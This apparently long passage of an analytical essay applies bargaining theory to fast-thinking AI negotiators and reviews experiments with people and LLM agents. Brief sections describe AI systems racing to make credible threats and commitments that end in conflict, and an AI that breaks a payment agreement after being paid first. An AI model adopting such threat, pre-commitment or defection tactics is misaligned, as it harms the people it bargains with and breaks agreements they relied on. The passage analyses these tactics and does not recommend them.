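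An AI that always answers within a minute can't use this tactic, because the buyer knows it has read the message and could reply. Its firm could switch it off for the weekend, but the tactic would work only if the buyer believed that nobody would switch it back on early.

Slowness can also help a party that has no commitment to make. In *Rethinking Bargaining Theory* (Smith 1998), an early draft with few finished results, either party can make an offer at any moment instead of taking turns. Each would prefer the other to go first, because whoever makes the first offer gives up the whole benefit of ending the wait. A party can strengthen its position by giving the other side the "silent treatment". An agent that answers every pause with a new proposal would do badly in such a negotiation.

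A party can also prove its patience by staying silent, if the other side is unsure of it. Binmore and colleagues' survey describes a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry in which a party chooses how long to wait before replying. Suppose the buyer loses $10 an hour from delay and thinks the AI is probably impatient and loses $40 an hour, but may be patient and lose only $1. The buyer opens by demanding the whole $400. An impatient AI gives in, but a patient one stays silent for ten hours, at a cost of $10, and then demands the whole $400 for itself. An impatient AI would have lost all $400 by waiting that long, so the buyer concludes that this AI is patient and accepts its demand.

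A delayed reply may be a clearer signal from an AI than from a person. A person who doesn't reply for ten hours may be asleep, while an agent that usually replies in a minute is probably waiting on purpose. But the delay proves nothing if the buyer knows that any agent can pause without losing anything.

Miettinen and Perea studied commitments that last for only one round, such as the limits a manager might give an agent before each exchange of offers. Both sides can announce a minimum at a small cost that rises with the amount. The proposer has no reason to do so because it chooses the offer, but the responder sets a minimum that leaves the proposer just willing to settle. This reverses the advantage of going first. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 47% and the responder 53%, instead of the other way round. When rounds last minutes, both shares are almost exactly 50%,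 so such limits matter only if a refusal causes a long or costly delay.

### Commitment by being first

A fast AI could try to bind itself before the human has decided anything. Suppose the manufacturer publishes software that can't sell below $990 and that nobody can alter. A buyer who believes this does best to pay $990 and gain $10. If the buyer has already signed an equally firm order never to pay more than $800, both sides lose the surplus.

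*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this incentive could lead AI systems to commit too early. An agent that looks only at the consequences of each choice gives in to a credible threat, so others gain by threatening it first. Such agents therefore want to commit before they have thought carefully, and two commitments made in ignorance of each other may conflict. In one example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying but define a fair demand differently, and they end up at war.

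In this argument, "first" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other's commitments, not to clock time. An AI that thinks for a subjective year about what the human might do could work out that the human will refuse to concede, and then give in before the human has said anything. Fast thinking helps an agent commit early, but it also lets it discover sooner that it has a reason to yield.

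A commenter on the post doubted that sensible agents would fall into such races and proposed a defence. If the AI thinks $200 is fair and the buyer insists on $240, the AI can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The buyer then gets a little less than $200 on average and gains nothing by insisting. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 2009, was less sure that it has a good solution even in theory. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, suggested that an agent could avoid giving way by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument.

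In practice, a commitment in an ordinary purchase holds only if no one can undo it. If the buyer can call the manufacturer and ask a manager to override the software, the $990 minimum is only an opening demand.

### A contest of stubbornness

A party that can't commit itself to a demand may still be able to pass for one that has. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assumed that each side has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible party can imitate a stubborn one and hope that the other side gives in.

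Let a_A and a_H be the shares that the AI and the human demand, which add up to more than 1. Each side can give in at any time and take what the other's demand leaves. If the human gives in while the AI is still holding out, the human gets 1 − a_A. By waiting, the human loses interest on that amount at a rate of r_H·(1 − a_A). But if the AI gives in first, the human gets a_H instead, a gain of a_A + a_H − 1.

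Let q_A be the rate at which the AI gives in. The human is indifferent between waiting and giving in when the cost of waiting equals the expected benefit:

r_H·(1 − a_A) = q_A·(a_A + a_H − 1)

So the AI gives in at the rate

q_A = r_H·(1 − a_A) / (a_A + a_H − 1)

The same reasoning for the AI's choice gives the human's rate:

q_H = r_A·(1 − a_H) / (a_A + a_H − 1)

How quickly each side gives in depends on the other's impatience. An impatient AI will keep waiting only if it expects the human to give in soon, so in equilibrium a flexible human gives in quickly. The AI loses as a result, because a human who is still holding out after a few days is probably stubborn.

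Suppose each side demands 60%, each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and the AI discounts on its own clock at k = 1,000. Then q_H is 100 per year and q_A is 0.1 per year. A party needs −ln(z)/q years to convince the other that it is certainly stubborn, where z is its initial chance of being stubborn. The human needs 17 days and the AI needs 46 years.

In equilibrium, both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn, because a flexible party gives in as soon as it is sure that the other never will. The AI can catch up only by giving in at the start with a probability of about 99%. An AI that holds out past the start is almost certainly stubborn. A flexible AI therefore nearly always gives in at once and gets the remaining 40%, or $160.

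That is far more than 40 cents, but only because the human demanded just 60%. If there are stubborn types with many different demands, the human can imitate a greedier one and still win. Abreu and Gul showed that as the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each side's share approaches the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. This is Rubinstein's result for equal, short delays, so the AI again gets 0.1%.

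Suppose two equally patient parties both discount at 5% a year by the wall clock and demand 60%. Neither has to give in at the start, and they wait about five years on average. Each expects the equivalent of $160 today, so the delay wastes $80 in total. The AI does better by asking for 55%, because it then needs less time than the human to prove itself stubborn. The human now gives in at the start with a probability of 40%, which raises the AI's expected gain to $184.

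The result also limits what an AI can gain by making offers quickly. In the alternating-offers model, an AI that prepares a contract 100 times faster than the human can get 99% of the surplus. In Abreu and Gul's model, the shares don't depend on who makes more offers, as long as both can make them often. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain that economists value this property because outsiders rarely know a negotiation's exact procedure. The model suits talks in which each side can make many offers before either could prove itself stubborn, and is less suited to a single exchange of contracts before a Friday deadline.

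Stubbornness may be more common among AI agents than among people, since an operator can write "never accept less than $850" in the prompt. When both parties make equal demands, the one more likely to be stubborn has an advantage, but a limited one, because the formula uses the logarithm of that likelihood. If 20% of AI agents and 1% of humans are stubborn, the advantage offsets the AI being 2.9 times as impatient as the human. To offset it being 18 times as impatient, about 77% of AI agents would have to be stubborn.

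Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Roger Myerson in which one party might be stubborn and the other is known to be flexible. The possibly stubborn party gets nearly its full demand, however impatient it is relative to the other, as long as each side loses little from each round of delay. A fixed minimum price could therefore help an impatient AI seller if the buyer is known to be flexible and thinks the minimum may be real.

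A party can secure something even without knowing what the other side expects. Wolitzky calculated the largest share that a party can guarantee itself by announcing its future demands, if it then has a chance z of being bound by them and the other side is flexible. That share is 1/(1 − ln z), or 18% when z is 1%, which comes to $71 for the machine part. The AI would open with a demand for $71 and raise it over time to compensate for its own losses from delay. At k = 1,000, the demand would grow by about 15% a day.

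Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a model by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti that applies when the human doesn't know how patient the AI is. In the model, one party may be patient or impatient, and both sides may be stubborn. As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, that party does as well as if everyone knew it was patient. An impatient AI would therefore gain almost $200 by keeping its discount rate secret. The result fails if some stubborn types can delay their first demand, because a patient AI can then distinguish itself from an impatient one.

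Outside options and deadlines can end such contests. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that if each side would rather leave than accept a stubborn opponent's terms, neither gains by imitating stubbornness, and they settle at once on Rubinstein's terms. Fanning added a deadline at a random date within a fixed period. If stubborn bargainers never change their demands, the division approaches Nash's regardless of how impatient each side is, because the contest lasts until the deadline is near, when delay becomes very harmful to both.

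Bargaining also changes if one side can call in a court or an arbitrator. In Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), a party with a justified claim issues an ultimatum at its first opportunity, while one without a justified claim may bluff. A party therefore looks less justified each time it lets an opportunity pass. If only one party can issue ultimatums and nearly all claims are unjustified, that party bargains as if its discount rate were at least as high as the rate at which its opportunities arrive. Under these conditions, a patient AI that could go to arbitration once a month on average would have an effective discount rate of 12 per year instead of 0.05, and its share against an equally patient human would fall from half to 0.4%. Being always ready to file a claim may thus weaken an AI's position, because the other side can take its silence as a sign that its claim is unjustified.

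### Prices that can change too easily

So far we have assumed that the AI knows what the part is worth to the buyer. If it doesn't, being able to revise its price quickly can hurt it, however patient it is.

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, imagined a seller of mineral water who stands at the source, pumps at no cost and can change the price at will. If the seller starts high and lowers the price rapidly, hoping to charge every customer almost the most they would pay, customers who know that a lower price is coming in a moment will wait for it. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that such a market would open at a price close to cost, and Gul and colleagues proved this under certain conditions.

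Suppose half the buyers value a product at $3 and half at $1. Once the first group has bought, the seller will charge $1. A buyer in the first group who waits for that price gains $2, which is worth 2δ now, so they will pay at most 3 − 2δ today. That maximum is $2 if δ is 0.5, but $1.02 if the next price comes so soon that δ is 0.99.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, gives a formula for a buyer whose valuation could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum with equal probability. The seller makes all the offers, its costs are zero, and both sides have the same discount factor. As a fraction of the maximum valuation, the opening price is

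√(1 − δ)·(1 − √(1 − δ)) / δ

Suppose an AI sells a software licence to a buyer who values it at between $0 and $1,000, and both sides discount at 5% per wall-clock year.

| How often the AI can change its price | Opening price | AI's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $500 | $250 |
| Once a year | $181 | $90 |
| Once a month | $61 | $30 |
| Once a day | $12 | $6 |
| Once an hour | $2.38 | $1.19 |
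| Once a minute | $0.31 | $0.15 |

The AI is equally patient in every row. It loses because each refusal suggests that the buyer values the licence less than the AI had thought, which gives the AI a reason to cut the price. A buyer who expects this has little reason to accept the current price if the next offer is a minute away.

Wolitzky explains the general result by considering a seller that skips one price and moves straight to the next. The seller loses a little revenue from buyers who would have paid the skipped price, but collects all its later revenue sooner. When prices change very often, few buyers are waiting at any one price, so skipping is worthwhile unless almost no profit is left. If every buyer values the product above the seller's cost, the price falls to the lowest valuation. If a machine part costs the seller $600 and the buyer values it at $700 or more, the price would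 fall towards $700.

The buyer's slowness gives the AI seller some protection. If the buyer checks the price only once a day, the buyer has to wait a day for a new price whether the AI revises it hourly or every minute, so the daily row is the better estimate. An AI buyer that keeps its valuation secret would do better against a seller that can revise prices every minute than against a human who revises them once a month.

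The near-zero prices in the table arise only if buyers are willing to wait and expect further cuts. If buyers can instead leave for an outside option, Wolitzky notes that the seller can hold the full monopoly price. Buyers who find that price too high leave immediately, so the seller has no reason to lower it. Even without outside options, if some buyers value the product at barely more than its cost, there are other equilibria in which the seller cuts prices slowly, because one unexpectedly fast cut would convince buyers that the price was about to collapse. In these equilibria, the AI seller can earn almost as much as if it never changed its price.

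A firm can check its sales records for this problem. If customers often ignore an AI's first price and buy after a reduction, they have learned to wait. The firm could then gain more from a price list that the AI can't change for a month than from a faster or more patient agent.

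## Checking the calculation against bargaining experiments

In the simplest version of the theory, an AI that runs 18 times faster than a human and discounts on its own clock gets about 5% of the surplus. Experiments can show whether real bargainers agree to such uneven divisions. In the experiments described here, researchers changed how much each side loses by refusing an offer, told agents how patient to be, or recorded which reply arrived first. None ran an AI at different speeds, so each experiment tests only one step of the calculation.

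### People who wait different lengths of time for their money

Most laboratory tests of Rubinstein's model only simulate delay, by shrinking the sum after each refusal or by letting the game end at random, and players collect their winnings at the end of the session. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* describes a test of this kind in which the two players had different discount factors. Players usually adjusted their opening proposals in the direction that would earn them the most in the short run, but they also tended to refuse unequal offers.

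In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) made people actually wait for their money. They had 348 students bargain in pairs over $50. Each refusal delayed one party's payment by a week and the other's by a month, as both knew. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game with nothing for either side. Every student played ten games, and the researchers paid out one of them, chosen at random. The longest wait was seven months.

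In an ordinary negotiation, a refusal delays both the talks and the money. Kim and colleagues separated these delays. The talks fitted into a session of about an hour and a half, so bargaining delay was negligible, while payoff delay ran to weeks or months. They could therefore randomly assign similar people to the two roles and make the same refusal cost one of them more than the other.

An AI that discounts on its own clock is in the monthly party's position, because the same delay after a refusal reduces the deal's value more for the AI than for the other side. A month is about 4.3 weeks, so the monthly party resembles an AI with k = 4.3. The comparison is imperfect because a student who waits a month for $25 doesn't spend the month thinking about the deal.

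The separation also avoids the problem in Kodritsch's example, where Eve gives in because she expects to hold out for too much later. Each student made all the decisions on one day, so nobody had to predict what they would accept in the future.

Patience helped, but none of the average differences reached 3.5% of the sum. Weekly parties who made the opening offer asked for 54.1% of the money on average, compared with 52.1% for monthly parties, and the gap grew to 3.2 percentage points in the last five games. About half of all opening offers were equal splits, which weekly parties proposed less often than monthly parties did.

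The theory doesn't predict a large gap here. Suppose the students discount money at 5% a year and value every dollar equally. With the 25% risk of the game ending, the discount factor for one refusal is 0.7493 for the weekly party and 0.7469 for the monthly one. Rubinstein's formula then gives the weekly party 57.5% and the monthly party 56.9% when each goes first, a gap of about half a point. The students' gap of two points corresponds to a discount rate of nearly 20% a year. Without the risk, the weekly party would get about 81%, so the breakdown risk removes most of the effect of patience.

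The formula is less accurate about the benefit of going first. It predicts that both types will ask for about 57%, several percentage points more than they did.

The timing of the first delay matters. When Kim and colleagues paid everyone a week later than before, weekly and monthly parties both asked for an average of 53.2%, and the advantage of patience was no longer statistically significant. The advantage reappeared among offers in which the proposer asked for more than half.

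In the other variation, each refusal delayed both parties' payments by a week, but one party had to wait an extra week for its payment even if they agreed immediately. That party asked for more, 53.3% against 51.9%, although the extra week should make no difference under exponential discounting. This fits a present bias, in which moving a payment from today to next week hurts more than moving it from next week to the week after. A supplier that normally gets paid 30 days after a sale may therefore care little about one more day of haggling, even if its staff are impatient about money they could have today.

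For a party's patience to affect the terms, the other side also has to recognise it. In a 2001 experiment by Manzini, which Kim and colleagues describe, proposers were told their opponent's measured discount factor. If the opponent refused an offer, payment came a month later instead of the next day. The offers were almost unrelated to the discount factors. Kim and colleagues measured some of their own students' time preferences after the bargaining, and these were also only weakly related to the students' demands. The difference between a week and a month is easier to grasp than the difference between two discount factors. An AI's impatience might likewise affect the terms it gets only when the human can see what the AI loses by waiting.

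There is less evidence from real markets. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a 2020 study of over 25 million negotiations on eBay found that more patient buyers got lower prices. This agrees with the theory, but patient buyers may also want the item less, which would lower the price for a different reason.

### When a wait feels longer

The closest human evidence on subjective time comes from *When Time Is Not Money* (Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues, 2016). Participants marked on a line, from "very short" to "very long", how long periods such as three months felt. In a preliminary study, people who marked the periods as longer gave higher estimates of how long a shape had stayed on a screen, although everyone saw it for 23 seconds. They also remembered being more impatient in their last negotiation.

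In the main study, 130 students in the United States and Lebanon played a trading game against a computer agent that followed the same rules with everyone. Students who felt that time passed more slowly tended to score lower and to keep less for themselves in their opening offers. The sense of slower time had a correlation of −0.22 with a student's own score and −0.29 with their lead over the agent, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores and 8% of the variation in leads.

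The impatience argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The students marked the line after the game, so a poor result may have influenced their answers. The American students felt time pass more slowly and scored lower than the Lebanese students, yet they took twice as long to finish, which is hard to explain by haste. Salmon and colleagues suggest that the games lasted longer because the Americans kept fewer of their promises and the agent responded in kind. The students also differed only in how long a period felt, while a fast AI does more thinking in the same period.

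### People bargaining with an AI

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants in Osaka bargained over 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. The game had at most three stages. The first player made the offer in stages 1 and 3, and the second player made it in stage 2. If they had no agreement after stage 3, both got nothing. Each stage of delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

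To find the predicted opening offer, we start at the end and assume that both players want only points.

1. In stage 3, the second player will get nothing by refusing, so the first player can keep practically all 100 points.
2. In stage 2, those 100 points are worth 60 to the first player because they come one stage later. The second player therefore offers 60 and keeps 40.
3. In stage 1, those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player. The first player therefore offers 16 and keeps 84.

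If the game could go on forever, Rubinstein's formula would put the opening offer at 21.

| Who made the opening offer | Who received it | Average or usual offer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | | 16 |
| Person | Person | 41.7 |
| Person | GPT-5.4 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Person | 40 |

GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games. Almost no human participant offered 16 or less. People were a little less generous to the AI than to each other, and they lowered their offers as they gained experience.

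An offer of 40 made sense against these opponents. People accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's offers of less than half, so it could expect at least 52 points. To do as well with an offer of 16, it would have needed people to accept about 61% of the time, even if we ignore what it might still win after a refusal. An AI that followed the theory exactly could easily have earned less.

In the basic human–AI games, people refused 18 of GPT-5.4's opening offers. Each time, they made a counteroffer that, after discounting, would have been worth less to them than the offer they had refused. On average they asked for about 81 points, which were worth 32 after discounting. Fu and colleagues regard refusals like these as a way to punish unfairness.

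GPT-5.4 did the same in 40 of its 41 refusals. Its counteroffers averaged between 58 and 59 points, close to the 60 that the theory predicts for stage 2. That left it with about 41 points, worth less than 17 after the delay. An agent that expected to make such a counteroffer should have accepted almost any opening offer above 17. The model bargained in stage 2 much as the theory predicts, but it didn't take the result into account when it answered in stage 1.

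Another condition is closer to commercial bargaining, in which an AI acts for somebody. Participants learned that their payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so they could infer that the AI's points might go to another participant. They accepted 97.6% of the AI's offers of less than half, compared with 86.0% when its points benefited nobody. Their opening offers to the AI barely changed. A firm's AI might therefore have fewer offers refused if the other side knows a person will gain from the deal.

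The discount factors in this game are very low. An AI with k = 1,000 and a 5% discount rate on its own clock would have a factor of 0.38 for a week's delay, close to the second player's 0.4. But Fu and colleagues discounted payoffs by stage of the game, so the time GPT-5.4 took to reply didn't affect anyone's payoff.

### Two AI agents

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each item cost 30 to make and sold in shops for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompt gave each agent both discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round, but no method for calculating the best offer.

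In the main comparison, Liang and Xu varied patience, the buyer's demand, who went first and how capable the models were. Together, these four factors explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share between deals. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained part, or about 14% of the total variation. The other 85% or so came from other sources, such as chance and differences between companies' models.

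The researchers also paired the strongest model from each company with those of the other two.

| Discount factors | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91.4% | 80.6% |
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13.1% | 46.1% |

Rubinstein's formula, averaged over who goes first, gives a patient buyer 89% and an impatient buyer 11%. The researchers' predictions differ slightly because they allow for the buyer's private information. When each of the nine models bargained with a copy of itself, patient buyers averaged 70.9% and impatient buyers 40.2%. Patience helped, as the theory predicts, but impatient buyers still got far more than 11%. Buyers in those games got 54.1% when they made the opening offer and 52.8% when they didn't, so going first hardly mattered.

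Buyers' average share varied widely with the company that built the model. It was 40% when OpenAI's models bargained with themselves, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers. A firm that estimates its agent's share from discount rates alone could therefore be wrong by tens of percentage points.

Liang and Xu also changed how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before each move. With more reasoning, the two sides agreed in fewer rounds, with no statistically significant change in the division. Both sides were copies of GPT-5.2 with the same reasoning setting, so this doesn't settle whether a faster thinker can outwit a slower one.

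### Correcting a predicted share

In both AI studies, the results lie between an equal split and the theoretical prediction. In the Osaka experiment, for example, the predicted offer of 16 is 34 points below an equal split. People offered each other 41.7, which is 8.3 points below an equal split, or 24% of the way to the prediction.

| Bargainers | Predicted movement, in percentage points | Actual movement | Fraction |
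|---|---|---|---|
| Person offering to a person | 34 | 8.3 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 offering to a person | 34 | 10 | 29% |
| Person offering to GPT-5.4 | 34 | 11.8 | 35% |
| Nine models, each against itself | 78 | 30.7 | 39% |
| Strongest models, against each other | 78 | 34.5 | 44% |

For the AI pairs, the movement is the change in the buyer's share when the buyer, instead of the seller, is the patient side.

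These fractions can be used to roughly correct the lopsided shares that the formula predicts. If both sides take time to prepare and answer, the formula gives 5.3% of the machine part's $400 surplus, or $21, to an AI seller with k = 18 that discounts on its own clock. That is 44.7 points below an equal split. If the bargainers move only 24% to 44% of the way from an equal split toward the formula's share, the AI gets between $121 and $157. The same correction reduces the patient agent's 60% share of the supplier's contract to between 52% and 54%.

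The correction relies on a few experiments with small or imaginary stakes. It may not hold for professional buyers, who may be more willing than students to accept an unequal but profitable deal. It also assumes that both sides know how much the AI loses from delay. If the human doesn't know, the division could be even closer to equal.

### Telling an agent how patient to be

A firm can set its agent's strategic patience (the discount factor in the prompt) separately from the firm's own economic patience (what delay costs the firm), no matter how fast the agent runs.

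In Rubinstein's model, the firm should choose the highest discount factor that the other side will believe. Suppose the other side has a factor of 0.9 and the firm's agent makes the first offer. The agent gets 53% of the surplus if it states a factor of 0.9, 27% if it states 0.7, and 16% if it states 0.4. The parties agree at once, so the firm never has to endure the delay its agent claims to tolerate.

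In the main tests by Liang and Xu, real agents needed about three rounds, while the theory predicts an average of 1.25. The extra rounds reduce the deal's value to the firm at the firm's own discount rate, so an agent that bargains too patiently can cost it money. To find the best instruction, the researchers gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then calculated the deal's value to a firm with a real factor of 0.9 or 0.7.

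| Firm's real factor per round | Best average instruction for a seller's agent | Best average instruction for a buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Match it, for all nine models | Match it for four models, understate patience for five |
| 0.7 | Overstate patience for seven models, match it for two | Match it for four models, overstate patience for three, understate it for two |

The sellers mostly fit the theory. In both rows, most sellers did best by appearing as patient as the experiment allowed. The highest factor tested was 0.9, so a seller with a real factor of 0.9 could show its real patience or understate it, but couldn't overstate it.

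The buyers' results fit the calculation less well. A buyer with a real factor of 0.9 gained 278 by telling GPT-4o-mini to use 0.7, and 234 by telling GPT-5-mini to do the same. These gains are large, since a deal on the best possible terms was worth about 1,560 on average. One reason may be that agents with a higher factor haggle for longer. When the seller's factor was 0.9, deals took 3.4 rounds with a buyer at 0.9 and 3.1 with a buyer at 0.7. But the extra delay lowers the deal's value to a buyer with a real factor of 0.9 by only about 3%, so it can explain only part of the gain.

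At a real factor of 0.9, choosing the best instruction for each situation would have added an average of 75 for buyers and 18 for sellers. Both figures are probably too high, because Liang and Xu used the same results to pick the best instruction and to measure its benefit. A firm should test an instruction on new negotiations before relying on it.

For most firms, both real factors in the table are also much too low. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a round would have to last about two years for the factor to fall to 0.9. A factor that low is realistic only if delay hurts the firm in some other way, such as a large risk of losing the deal after each refusal. Firms that don't face such harm can leave discounting out of the prompt. When Liang and Xu did this, negotiations took 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4, and the agents created just as much total value.

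These results also depend on the other side knowing and believing the stated factor. A human supplier has no guarantee that the factor is accurate and may suspect that the agent's patience is only an instruction in its prompt.

The agent must also act on the instruction. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house with copies of themselves. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The prompts described one or both sides as strong (little time pressure and a good alternative) or weak (high time pressure and a poor alternative). When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak.

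GPT-4o-mini was also one of the nine models in Liang and Xu's study, so the age of the models can't fully explain the different results. The form of the instruction may matter, since Liang and Xu gave their agents numerical discount factors and a payoff formula, while Shah and colleagues assigned levels of time pressure. Shah and colleagues also changed time pressure and outside options together, so their results don't show how the models would respond to time pressure alone. Before a firm relies on an agent's strategic patience, it can run the same negotiation with two different instructions and check that the terms change.

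### Replying first

An agent's speed can also help it win a customer before any bargaining starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shopped for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor. Other agents answered questions for the businesses and sent proposals with prices. The customer's agent could pay for any proposal it received, and its instructions were to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

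The researchers recorded whether the agents chose the first, second or third proposal to arrive. Every model strongly favoured the first, which agents chose 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

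The order of the search results mattered much less. When a list contained three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each about equally often. They could apparently compare options that arrived together, but when proposals arrived one at a time, they tended to accept the first adequate one.

Accepting the first proposal harms customers only when a better one is on its way. Customers did worse when their agents saw 100 search results instead of three, with losses of 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early acceptance contributed to these losses, because a longer list makes it more likely that a poor match replies first. They didn't isolate that cause, and models released since 2025 may be more willing to wait.

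In this kind of market, the size of the lead doesn't matter. A supplier's agent that replies in 40 seconds beats a sales representative who needs 30 minutes, and running it 1,000 times faster would help only against other fast agents. Speed helps the agent get the deal, but once the parties start exchanging offers, answering quickly lowers the AI's share in the alternating-offers model.

The experiment involved only AI customers, so it doesn't show whether people favour the first reply as strongly. A firm that uses an AI buyer can protect itself by having the buyer collect proposals until a fixed time and then compare them. If the deadline is the end of the working day, the proposals will include the sales representative's offer.

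## Timing payments and penalties in a lasting agreement

Parties who expect to deal with each other for months or years, such as a firm and its regular supplier, can bargain over the timing as well as the size of each share. If one is much less patient than the other, changing the order of payments can leave both better off.

### Paying the impatient side first

Suppose an AI and a human can gain $400 together today and another $400 in 30 days. The AI runs 1,000 times as fast as the human (k = 1,000), and each discounts at 5% per year of its own time. The AI's discount rate per wall-clock year is therefore r_A = 50, and the human's is r_H = 0.05. Over 30 days, the AI's discount factor is 0.0164 and the human's is 0.996.

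| Plan | AI receives | Human receives | Worth to AI now | Worth to human now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split on both dates | $200 now, $200 later | $200 now, $200 later | $203 | $399 |
| AI first, human later | $300 now | $100 now, $400 later | $300 | $498 |

The total is the same in both plans. In the second, the AI gets an extra $100 today and gives up $200 it would have received in 30 days, which is worth only $3.28 to it now. The human gives up $100 today and receives an extra $200 in 30 days.

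The gain from changing the order of payments comes from the difference in patience. Suppose both sides discount at 5% a year, but the AI measures time on its own clock, which runs 18 times as fast as the human's (k = 18). Then $200 due in 30 days is worth $186 to the AI and $199 to the human, so changing the order can create at most $13 of value. If both discount by the wall clock instead, they gain nothing from the change, however fast the AI thinks.

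*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) studies trades over time between two players who face the same choices again and again. If the players are equally patient, their average payoffs are always a mixture of the payoffs possible in a single round. If they are also patient enough, they can sustain any such mixture that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Neither result holds when their discount rates differ. Trading over time can then make both players better off than any mixture would, but they can't sustain many of these trades, however patient they are.

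A prisoner's dilemma from *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) shows why. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Here the AI is the first player, and its payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Human cooperates | Human cheats |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
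| AI cheats | 9, 0 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the rounds are short and the human lets the AI have 9 per round for the first 30 days. With r_A at 50, those days account for 98% of the relationship's value to the AI but only 0.4% of its value to the human. If the human then gets 7 in every later round, the averages are about 8.9 for the AI and 7.0 for the human. Both are far above the 5 that each gets from steady cooperation.

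But the AI would stop cooperating on day 31, because the plan then gives it 0 per round and it can always get at least 4 by cheating. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that no pair of discount factors can sustain averages this close to both players' maximums.

A lasting plan has to leave the AI at least 4 per round after the first month. The human can then average up to 5.4 if both sides cooperate in four rounds for every round in which only the human cheats. The overall averages can come close to 9 for the AI and 5.4 for the human, provided that payoffs lose little value for either side from one round to the next and the human is sufficiently more patient than the AI. Both still do better than under steady cooperation, although the human gains much less than in the plan that collapses. A longer relationship also makes more trades possible, as Fujishige and Chen (2013) proved for two-player games.

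People find such trades easily when they can talk first. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (2023), Agranov, Kim and Yariv had pairs play a game in which one player earned 6 points and the other 1 if they coordinated, and neither earned anything if they didn't. After each round, one player had a 30% chance of continuing to earn and the other a 90% chance, which affects expected earnings in the same way as discounting. In 93% of these games, the impatient player took the 6 points for the first two or three rounds and the patient player took them from then on. When both players had a 90% chance, 91% of pairs took turns taking the 6 points.

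Taking turns, with the impatient player first, would have earned that player 6.9 points on average and the patient player 33.7. The trade, which gives the impatient player the first two rounds, raises these averages to 7.9 and 50.5. However, neither player could gain by breaking the plan later, since failing to coordinate earned nothing. The experiment therefore shows that people can find the trade, but not that they would keep to it when they could gain by cheating.

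### Once the AI has its money

The two-date example has the same weakness as the plan that collapsed on day 31. When the second $400 becomes available, the AI has already received its $300 and is due nothing more. If it refuses to cooperate unless it gets half, the human may have to agree. The human ends up with $100 now and $200 later, which is worth $100 less than splitting both sums equally. A human who foresees this won't pay early without some way to hold the AI to the deal. If the AI acts for a manufacturer, a contract with the manufacturer may be enough, but that option isn't available when the AI bargains for itself.

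Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analysed what happens when one party always honours the current terms but the other can break them. In one of his examples, an employee can take the wage without doing the work. Unless the employee has all the bargaining power from the start, under the best agreement the employee at first works harder and harder for pay that barely compensates for the effort, and later receives the full value of the work. Loans similarly start small and grow as the relationship continues.

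Late rewards work better in this model because a bonus due in the fifth year gives the employee a reason to behave in all five years, while the same bonus paid in the first year gives no reason to behave afterwards. Ray assumed that both parties discount at the same rate, so postponing the bonus doesn't waste its value.

When an AI is impatient, the human has a reason to pay it early, because it values early money more, but also a reason to pay it late, because it will then keep cooperating. Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, found that the best long-term contracts with an impatient agent generally alternate between favouring the agent and favouring the other party. A human might, for example, give an AI generous terms for a few weeks, then worse terms with the promise of another generous period, so that the AI never waits long for a reward and always has another to look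 forward to.

### Lending to a faster mind

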